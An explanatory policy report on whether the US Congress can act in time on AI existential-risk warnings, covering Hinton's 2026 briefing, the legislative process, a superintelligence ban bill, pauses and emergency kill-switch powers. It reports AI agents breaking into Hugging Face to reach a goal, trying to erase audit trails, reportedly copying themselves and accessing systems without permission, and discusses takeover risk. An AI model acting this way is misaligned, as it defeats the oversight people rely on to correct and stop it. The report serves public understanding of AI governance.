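# Whether lawmakers can act in time on warnings of existential risk from AI, and how such warnings reach them

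## What Congress was told in September 2026, and what acting on it would take

On 16 September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, met privately with members of the United States Congress to warn them about existential risk from artificial intelligence, meaning the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Researchers disagree about how large that risk is, and some think it negligible. Asked how long Congress had to put safeguards in place, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, 2026, citing an NBC News report of 17 September).

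### The briefing

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, convened the meeting. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported it a week ahead. The plan was for a private one-hour session open to both parties, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Sanders had arranged for two speakers besides Hinton. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk. Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher, had investigated the July breach in which OpenAI's AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. None of the three speakers is known for doubting the risk.

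Sanders invited members of both parties, but nearly everyone who came was a Democrat. John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican, according to *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), an account of the NBC report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS.

The event was a briefing, not a hearing, so there was no transcript or sworn testimony. HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) points out that the public knows only what participants told reporters on the way out. The accounts differ on where Hinton gave his figure. NDTV Profit reports that he gave it in the room, while SBS and HuffPost Greece report that he gave it to reporters afterwards. A more serious problem with the format is that nobody outside can check what probability the speakers put on disaster, if they gave one, or exactly what they asked members to do.

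Hinton told the press that forecasts for superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human, used to put it thirty or fifty years away, then ten or twenty, and that many researchers now say a few years. He said that AI has begun to design better AI, and that the process will get out of control unless people slow it down. He called the Hugging Face breach a "little Chernobyl". In AI policy, the term for such an event is a "warning shot", a real but limited incident that shows a larger danger is possible.

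The quoted remarks contain no calculation that leads from "a few years" to "maybe a year". One plausible reading is that safeguards have to be in place well before superintelligence arrives, because a self-reinforcing process may be hard to stop halfway. The one-year estimate is one eminent scientist's judgement, not a measurement.

The members who spoke afterwards sounded alarmed. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, told NBC that only the last few minutes remained to gain meaningful control over agents that, she said, had started to copy themselves. Sanders saw a growing sense of urgency among his colleagues. Kennedy claimed much less. He argued that Congress ought to take seriously even a one per cent chance of AI becoming an independent species superior to humans, and said he did not think Congress was ready to attempt a worldwide solution.

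### What the warning is about

Hinton used the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. In a mild form, models write code and run experiments for the companies that train them, while people choose the direction. In the full form, the systems would carry out the whole research programme without people. Hinton's remark that AI has reached recursive self-improvement is much easier to defend for the mild form than for the full one.

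A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is much faster than the recent trend. A new training method or a sudden increase in computing power could cause one. A jump caused by recursive self-improvement is usually called an intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement could also happen without a jump, if AI took over more and more of AI research while progress stayed near its old pace. Officials would have years to watch that happen, whereas an intelligence explosion might give them months or less.

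The claim that Congress has about a year only makes sense if AI progress is about to speed up, which is why so much of the argument is about sudden jumps in capability. Existential risk does not strictly require such a jump, because people could also hand over control gradually, without any single alarming month.

### How a warning becomes a federal law

First, someone in a member's office has to take on the subject. This is usually a legislative assistant, who covers AI alongside several other subjects, reads the bills and recommends votes. A legislative director supervises, and the few specialists mostly work for committees. The law lets a House member employ up to 18 permanent staff, many of whom work in the district on constituents' problems. Meetings on Capitol Hill commonly last fifteen to thirty minutes, so Sanders's hour was generous, but an aide who wanted to check the experts' claims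 would have had to do so around their other work.

Once a member introduces a bill, it goes to the committee or committees with jurisdiction over its subject. No single committee covers AI, so in the Senate a bill might go to Commerce, Judiciary, Homeland Security or Armed Services, depending on what it regulates and how its sponsors drafted it. The committee's chair decides whether the bill gets a hearing and a markup, the session at which members amend it and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired Commerce, told NBC in the week of the briefing that he hoped to mark up a bill on catastrophic risk, but that it was still unclear whether the parties could agree on one. Senators have talked about creating a new committee to cover all of AI, but they had not decided by 4 December, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing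 AI’s worst harms* (2026).

AI bills can stall or fail even after passing committee or winning support in both parties. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, complained in September that an AI bill had passed the Commerce Committee in 2024 and that Democrats had held it up since. He was speaking in a Fox News interview quoted by the conservative site RedState in *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026). Under the previous majority leader, the Democrat Chuck Schumer, bills on deceptive AI in elections and on high-risk AI systems also failed despite bipartisan support. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from the talks, as Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*.

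A bill also needs floor time, which is scarce. The Senate majority leader largely controls which bills reach the floor, and in the House the Speaker does so with the help of the Rules Committee. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that, the day before the briefing, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing the leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. The House leaders disagreed about whether Congress needed to act. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to, while Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called for immediate action. Two days after the briefing, the House had gone home early and would not return until after the November elections, according to McDaniel's *Despite calls for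 Congress to take action on AI* (2026). The Senate stayed somewhat longer. By 28 September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the elections concerned household electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

The Senate can pass a bill in minutes by unanimous consent if no senator objects. Kennedy tried this on the day of the briefing with a bill to make developers of advanced AI build in a "kill switch", but a single objection, from Rand Paul of Kentucky, blocked it. Paul wondered whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and he offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy turned that down because another study would mean more delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

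Without unanimous consent, opponents can keep debate going until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. A majority party with fewer than 60 seats needs votes from the other party on almost any contested bill. Even with 60 votes, ending debate takes time. Senate rules require a day's wait before the vote and allow up to 30 hours of debate after it, and a minority can force this sequence more than once on the same bill. Some budget measures are exempt from the 60-vote threshold, but a safety rule for AI developers would probably not qualify, because its main effect is not on spending or revenue.

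Both chambers must then pass the same text. The hardest disagreement on AI may be over preemption, or whether a federal law should override the laws that states have already passed. WYSO reported that House Republican leaders favoured broad limits on state regulation, while many Democrats and some Republicans who defend states' rights opposed them. AP reported that the dispute was still open in December.

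If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Donald Trump opposed regulating AI at the time of the briefing, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He had also dismissed the warnings as a "hoax", as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*. A bill that he is determined to stop would need 67 votes in a full Senate rather than 60.

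Even after a bill is signed, its requirements often take time to come into force, because many statutes set a goal and leave an agency to write the detailed rules. The agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, answer the important ones, publish a final rule and allow 30 days before it takes effect. Companies can then challenge the rule in court. Congress can avoid much of this by writing precise duties and a start date into the statute, but that makes the statute harder to draft. Paul's question about prescription software is about what counts as an "advanced" system, and Congress, an agency or a court will have to answer it.

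The Congress that Hinton addressed ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then expires, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again in the next Congress.

### Response time and warning time

Warning time is the time from the first sign officials could recognise to the point after which a response no longer works. If a model showed in January that it could carry out AI research unaided, and by October nobody could shut down its successors, the warning time was nine months. Response time is what a government needs to get from that same first sign to a working measure. Action comes in time only if

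response time (recognise + decide + enact + put into effect) < warning time.

Each part can be slow for its own reasons:

- Recognise: officials learn of the sign and accept that it is one, as Kennedy did when he said that a one per cent chance was enough, and as Trump did not.
- Decide: enough of them settle on a measure, which had not happened on 15 September, when The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* found House members split between banning superintelligence and taking small steps.
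- Enact: both chambers pass one text and it survives the president's desk, a stage that Kennedy's bill never got near.
- Put into effect: agencies write the rules and companies comply, since a law requiring a kill switch protects nobody until developers have built one that works.

Two members of Congress moved faster than Congress as a whole. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a kill-switch bill of their own about a week before 6 August, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). They took a few weeks at most to recognise the problem and decide on a response. Congress as a whole had completed neither step by December, when AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill.

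The inequality also depends heavily on when the warning time is taken to begin. If the July breach was the first sign, about five months have passed by December. Others would say the first real sign has yet to come, so all of the warning time is still ahead. Warning time is also harder to estimate than response time, because governments have a long record of past responses, while the length of a warning is certain only once it is over.

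Suppose, based on Hinton's figure, that safeguards have to be working by mid-September 2027. The next Congress, in which AP expects the new Democratic majority to take up AI, will then have about eight and a half months. If it passes a law in six, an agency has around 75 days left. A 30-day comment period and the usual 30-day wait take up 60 of them, leaving about two weeks to draft the proposal, read the comments and write the final rule. Agencies can skip some steps when they show good cause, and Congress could write a statute that needs no rules. Without one of these shortcuts, a year is enough only if Congress passes the law in much less than six months.

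People who accept this arithmetic draw different conclusions. Sanders and others argue that Congress must legislate now, before anyone has proved the danger, because proof may come too late. A second group wants governments to do the slow parts ahead of time by creating emergency powers (authority for an official to act at once when a stated danger appears) and triggers (observable conditions, fixed in advance, that put a prepared measure into effect). Opponents of both approaches think that laws passed quickly in response to warnings of extinction would do more harm than good.

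## The view that Congress must act now, before the danger is proven

People who want Congress to legislate before anyone has proved the danger rely on four premises:

1. AI capabilities may jump within a few years.
2. If people lose control of the systems that result, they will not get it back.
3. Firm evidence of the danger may arrive only when it is too late to use.
4. Congress takes longer to pass a law than the jump would take.

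If all four are true, a Congress that waits for proof will act too late. The argument does not require disaster to be likely, and its supporters disagree widely about the odds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from that claim, then considers what governments should do if the chance is "only" 10 per cent. Hinton has put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California at Berkeley, told AP that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence is "comparable to playing Russian roulette", a chance of about 17 per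 cent if he meant it literally.

One way to write the reasoning is as an inequality. Acting now is better than waiting if

p × d × L > C

where p is the chance that the danger is real, d is how much acting now, instead of waiting for firm evidence, improves the odds of averting it, L is the size of the loss, and C is the cost of acting. Supporters treat L as so large that even a small p is enough. But d matters as much as p. If Congress would still have time after firm evidence came in, d is close to zero, and much of the case for acting now disappears. So the argument depends heavily on timing.

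### Hinton's dates

Hinton is the best-known source for the claim that time is short, and his timelines have changed a lot. In December 2024 he told BBC Radio 4 that most experts thought AI would probably become smarter than people within twenty years, according to *Geoffrey Hinton avertizează*, a Romanian account of the interview. In September 2026 he said Congress had about a year to act. On 13 November he spoke to European Union leaders in Dublin, at their first summit devoted to AI.

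Two days before the summit, Hinton said he had been telling people that AI might become smarter than humans "within 10 years", but had since heard Paul Christiano say it might happen in 18 months. "And that's terrifying," he said, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training method behind today's chatbots, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. In the week of Hinton's remarks, he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. Some coverage confused the two men's forecasts. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*, which follows a report in the *Telegraph*, opens by saying that Hinton gave European leaders the three-year figure, although its later quotations show that it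 was Christiano's.

These numbers refer to different things. The ten years and the 18 months are guesses about when AI might overtake people, the three years refer to a takeover, and the one year is a deadline for safeguards. Someone could believe without contradiction that superintelligence might arrive in May 2028 and that safeguards must be working by September 2027. A bigger problem is that Hinton was mostly passing on other people's forecasts, so a legislator who has heard from both men has heard something closer to one forecast than two. In September he cited what "a lot of the researchers are saying", and in November he cited Christiano.

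Hinton has also been wrong about timing before. In 2016 he predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete within five years. According to Observer's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns Current A.I. May Soon Grow* (2025), he now says he was wrong by a factor of three, partly because he underestimated how conservative the medical profession is. That mistake may not carry over to AI research, since doctors' caution doesn't slow work inside an AI company, but it is still a reason to treat "maybe a year" as a rough guess. Supporters can accept this and still want Congress to act now, because a safeguard may be worthless if it arrives even two months late, whereas having it two years early only has some drawbacks.

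### Why waiting for proof might fail

Christiano's argument about control starts from the Hugging Face breach. He says the agents taking a cybersecurity test broke in because they thought the platform might hold useful information. He expects future agents to treat people as one more obstacle and to look for ways around them. He said in Toronto that a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died.

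Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing the fault, but nobody could fix a superintelligence that had already taken control. The safety method would therefore have to work the first time anyone relied on it.

The breach is good evidence that agents will break security rules to reach a goal, but much weaker evidence that people could not regain control afterwards, since OpenAI worked out what had happened and disclosed it the same month. The difficulty for supporters is that only an actual failure to regain control would prove conclusively that people cannot regain it.

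The International AI Safety Report calls a broader version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, chairs the report, and some thirty governments back it. AI capabilities can rise quickly and unexpectedly, while good studies of the risks take time. Officials may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary if they act on early evidence, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared, and a sudden leap in capability could even make it impossible to respond.

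The report discusses two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments and companies can prepare measures that take effect when new evidence of risk appears, or require developers to show evidence of safety before releasing a model. The report does not recommend any particular law, so people who cite it as support for a ban go further than it does.

Hinton and Bengio personally went further in October 2025, when they signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. This would shift the burden of proof from critics, who now have to show that superintelligence is dangerous, to developers, who would have to show that it is safe. It is unclear how anyone could establish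 a consensus about a system that nobody has built.

The evidence may get harder to read. Nat Purser, who works on policy at a non-profit that supports compulsory audits of AI developers, told AP that oversight becomes more difficult as models become more powerful. The agents in the July breach also tried to erase their audit trails, according to NDTV Profit. But evidence of bad behaviour has been plentiful. The sponsors of the main bill point to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which models accessed outside systems without permission, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Congress is unlikely to lack warning shots, but it may not have evidence that such incidents lead to permanent harm until it is too late.

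### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most far-reaching bill based on this view is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, a week after Hinton's briefing. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee and the House bill to Oversight and Government Reform, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

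Press accounts differ on what the bill would ban because its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence during September. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance "across most domains". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), which draws on the text of the bill, also gives the narrower definition. Under both definitions, a system counts as superintelligence if it could bring about humanity's disempowerment, however it compares with people on other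 tasks.

The change matters because a ban on systems that "match" people across a broad range of tasks could arguably have outlawed a product released the same day the sponsors published their first definition. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI released its Astra model that day, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals human reasoning. The newer wording is less restrictive, but someone still has to list the domains and decide what counts as "most" of them.

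The clause about disempowering humanity is harder to enforce. A regulator cannot safely test whether a finished system could overthrow the government, and prosecuting anyone afterwards would be too late. The bill partly addresses this by banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* also lists evading shutdown commands, unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement.

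Regulators can test for these abilities before they cause a disaster, so this is probably the most practical part of the ban. It may also be the first part to affect current products. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, but models already in use have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. The effect on current products would depend largely on how strictly officials interpret the list.

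The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which it defines by a threshold of 10^25 computing operations used in training. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would take about a month to perform that many. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice the threshold, so the pause would cover essentially every frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of its day). A 2025 bill by Hawley and Blumenthal sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, according to the unofficial tracker Congress Docket.

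A threshold like this is easy to state and fairly easy to check, because training on that scale needs a large data centre. But it measures the computation used to train a system, not what the system can do, and as training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computation. The bill would have the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence adjust the threshold every year.

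According to The Standard, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy unreleased ones, during the pause. Fine-tuning is additional training that changes how a finished model behaves. Developers use it to correct dangerous behaviour as well as to add abilities, so the pause would also block safety fixes unless the text makes an exception.

The pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and approval before each public release. The department could order a dangerous system taken off the internet or disabled.

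Decision-makers at companies, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations. Sanders and Casar compare these prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could forfeit assets and be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

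The bill has some support inside the industry. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors for taking the problem seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

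### Pausing to gain time

A pause can also appeal to people who do not want a permanent ban, because it slows AI down instead of asking Congress to speed up. Phil Aroneanu, who directs the group Irreplaceable, told AP that halting frontier development would give a slow-moving Congress enough time to write good legislation. In early December, his group launched a campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a milder argument in a September essay about gaining "an extra year or two". The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* also called for slowing down to gain time.

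The idea dates back to at least 2023. An open letter that year, quoted in a draft bill dated 24 March from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and urged governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to building data centres, partly to give the government time to create safeguards, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

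The proposals differ in what they would stop and for how long:

| Proposal | What it would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Hinton, Bengio and others, October 2025 | Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it is safe |
| *An International Agreement*, November 2025 | Superintelligence, in all participating countries | Adequate safeguards exist, potentially decades |
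| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, March 2026 | New data centres | Congress enacts safeguards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence | Permanent |
| The same bill | Training above 10^25 operations | New department has staff and rules |
| Irreplaceable, December 2026 | All frontier development | Congress has had time to legislate |

Someone can support one of these without supporting the others. For example, a person who thinks superintelligence could eventually be safe might sign the October 2025 statement but oppose a permanent ban.

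If a pause stops only training and companies keep building data centres, they will have far more computing power when it ends, and the next models could be a larger step up than they would otherwise have been. The March proposal would limit this effect, but it would do much more harm to uses of AI that nobody considers dangerous.

### Whether Congress could pass a pause in time

A bill to pause AI development would face the same obstacles as any other bill, so if passing a law takes longer than a jump in AI capabilities, the pause could also come too late.

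Supporters have a reasonable answer for the last stage of the process, because the bill's pause starts on signature and needs no agency rules first. AI development would also wait while officials hire staff and draft rules, instead of continuing as it would under an ordinary statute, so companies would have a strong interest in getting the department running. But the pause has no fixed end, and a Senate that was slow to confirm the department's leaders could prolong it for years without another vote.

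The answer does not help with the earlier stages. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original supporters, called for a pause and a ban to top the party's agenda "on day 1". Her colleagues will have to introduce the bill again in January. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, and the bill's charters and approvals come close to such licensing. Without Trump's agreement, they would have to override a veto. If Hinton's one-year figure is right, this bill is very unlikely to become law in time.

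Aroneanu expects the politics to change abruptly. He told AP that even people in the "let it rip" camp now see that their position is hard to hold, and that when it breaks, "it's going to break dramatically". A September AP-NORC poll, in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, gives this some support. But people can think that without wanting to halt AI, and the poll doesn't show which bill a senator should vote for.

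### Whether development would move abroad

Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. If American companies stop, Chinese ones could catch up, and the most capable systems would then be beyond American law. Casar replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair argument for regulation, but it does not answer the objection about Chinese companies.

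The bill offers a better answer, since it would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere. The sponsors want export controls to support these agreements. *An International Agreement* describes a possible treaty in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs and tracks AI chips to check compliance. It concedes that the political will for this does not yet exist, and that new training methods could weaken the limits.

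Some legislators abroad also want bans. One supporter of a British ban warned colleagues that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", in a speech quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. None of these efforts binds China. Two days before the bill's formal introduction in the House, Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

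People who accept the four premises think this is a mistake about what the winner would gain. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and its rivals lose nothing by stopping as well. An agreement to stop is therefore easier to imagine than one in which each side gives up a real advantage. But this argument only persuades governments that already believe control would fail, and a government that expects to stay in control still has a reason to race.

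The risk of a short pause depends largely on the size of the American lead. A one-year pause would put Chinese developers in front if they are three months behind, but not if they are two years behind. Trump said in the same speech that America was leading China "by a lot". If he is right, a short pause is safer than his argument about the race implies.

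## The view that governments should prepare emergency powers and triggers

People who favour emergency powers and triggers want Congress to write into law now what the government can do if specific dangers arise, and leave more contested rules for later. A senator who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in five will probably never agree on a ban with one who puts it at one in a thousand. But they could still agree that if a model copies itself out of its developer's control, somebody in government should be able to order it switched off within days.

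The aim is to shorten response time. If Congress has already decided what should happen and authorised an official to do it, only two of the four parts remain when a danger appears: recognising it and carrying out the measure.

The expected cost is also lower than that of a pause. A pause costs C whether or not the danger is real, whereas a prepared measure costs

K + q × C

where K is the cost of getting ready and q is the chance that the trigger condition ever arises. Suppose preparation costs $200 million and a halt would cost $100 billion. A sceptic who puts q at 1 per cent expects to pay $1.2 billion. Someone who puts q at 50 per cent expects to pay about $50 billion, but that person also thinks the country will probably need the halt. The formula assumes that officials use the power only when the condition really holds. A legislator who expects them to misuse it will put q much higher,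 and may oppose the power without having any view about whether AI is dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, is some sign that such agreement is possible. It would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power over advanced AI models, and three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026). But six sponsors are far from a majority, and preparation saves time only if Congress passes the enabling law, by its usual slow process, before the emergency.

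### If-then commitments

AI companies already use a version of this idea, called if-then commitments, which pair a condition with a response. For example, a developer might commit not to release a model without certain safeguards if the model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The developer can make this commitment without predicting when a model will reach that point. Holden Karnofsky set out the approach in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that he first proposed it with nation states in mind.

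The companies' commitments have weaknesses as a substitute for law. Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers publish quite different thresholds, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. Anthropic's February 2026 policy makes any slowdown depend on what its rivals verifiably do. A company also cannot give itself the power to inspect a competitor or close another company's data centre.

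A government version needs several things in place beforehand, starting with monitoring, because the first signs will probably appear inside the companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments consider making developers report standard measures, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce. It says that existing reporting laws either do not properly cover AI research inside the companies or do not specify which measures to report. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

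The next requirement is a trigger that people with different views can check. "Superintelligence is near" is a poor trigger because experts will argue about it. "The model's weights are on a server its developer does not control" is much better. (Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model.)

The law then has to name one official to make the decision, so that agencies don't spend the first week arguing over who is in charge. It also has to specify what that official can order, and companies must already have built the means to comply. Finally, someone independent should review the order, which should expire unless the official can justify it again.

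### From trigger to order

Mengesha and colleagues ask what a government would do if an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud servers. The table follows that scenario, assuming the FRONTIER Act is law and its reporting system works. Every duration is an illustrative guess except the 72-hour limit, which is in the bill.

| Step | Time taken | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff notice odd traffic and confirm that the weights have left | 12 hours | 12 hours |
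| The developer reports to the Commerce Department (the bill allows 72 hours) | 24 hours | 36 hours |
| Officials check the report and draft a preliminary determination | 24 hours | 60 hours |
| The Secretary of Commerce consults an adviser and signs a provisional order | 6 hours | 66 hours |
| Officials serve the order and alert the cloud company | 2 hours | 68 hours |
| The developer suspends the model, and the cloud company closes the rented accounts | 12 hours | 80 hours |

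That is three days and eight hours, compared with the many months a new statute would take. The total depends heavily on the reporting deadline. If the developer uses its full 72 hours, the total rises to more than five days. The AI Kill Switch Act gives developers 15 days to report, which would push the total past 17 days if a developer used them all.

Review starts once the order is in force. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days, so if both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new written finding based on the facts at that time.

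### Three drafts compared

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the FRONTIER Act. Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supports the bill, traces it to a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for the pause in Sanders's bill.

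Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). The text carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. So the sponsors could move quickly partly because they already had a bill written, a small example of how preparation can help.

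The British draft is NC12, an amendment to a cyber security bill, published as *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026). Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it with eleven co-sponsors, including two Conservatives and a member of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes it as a power to close data centres hosting AI that critically threatens infrastructure or national security.

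| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of State |
| On what evidence | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk"; a preliminary determination is enough for the first 45 days | A determination that a "covered incident" has already occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has contributed to a compromise of important computer systems, and that this poses a catastrophic risk |
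| What the official can stop | Development, release or internal use of a model, in whole or in part | Running the model, user access, particular accounts, or the whole system | Data centres, or AI systems that they make available to many people or to essential services |
| Appeal | Hearing at the Commerce Department, then federal court once there is a final order | Petition within 48 hours, answer within five days, then a federal appeals court | High Court, for enforcement action such as closing premises |
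| Expiry | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | None stated | None stated |
| Status, December 2026 | Not law; in the House since 23 July | Not law; in the House since 23 July | Before the Commons on 16 June; the parent bill had reached committee in the Lords by September |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu called for Congress to pass his own bill within the year, according to his office. That is very unlikely, because AP reported in December that Congress had no consensus, and both bills expire on 3 January.

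The British bill may have better prospects than either, but NC12 may not. NC12 was one of many amendments before MPs on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill then moved to the House of Lords, and the *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (UK Parliament, 2026) shows it in Grand Committee. A single objection there can block any amendment, so a proposal like NC12 has little chance at that stage unless ministers accept it.

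#### How bad things must be

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. "Imminent" means the risk is present or impending, so the Secretary can act before anyone dies.

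The definition closely follows SB 53, a 2025 California law written to set what companies should disclose. A threshold that works for a disclosure rule may work badly for an emergency order, because the Secretary would have to connect strange behaviour in a data centre to 50 future casualties within a day or two. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* makes the related criticism that developers would have to report any loss of control over a model, even a harmless one, but the Secretary could act only on a large danger.

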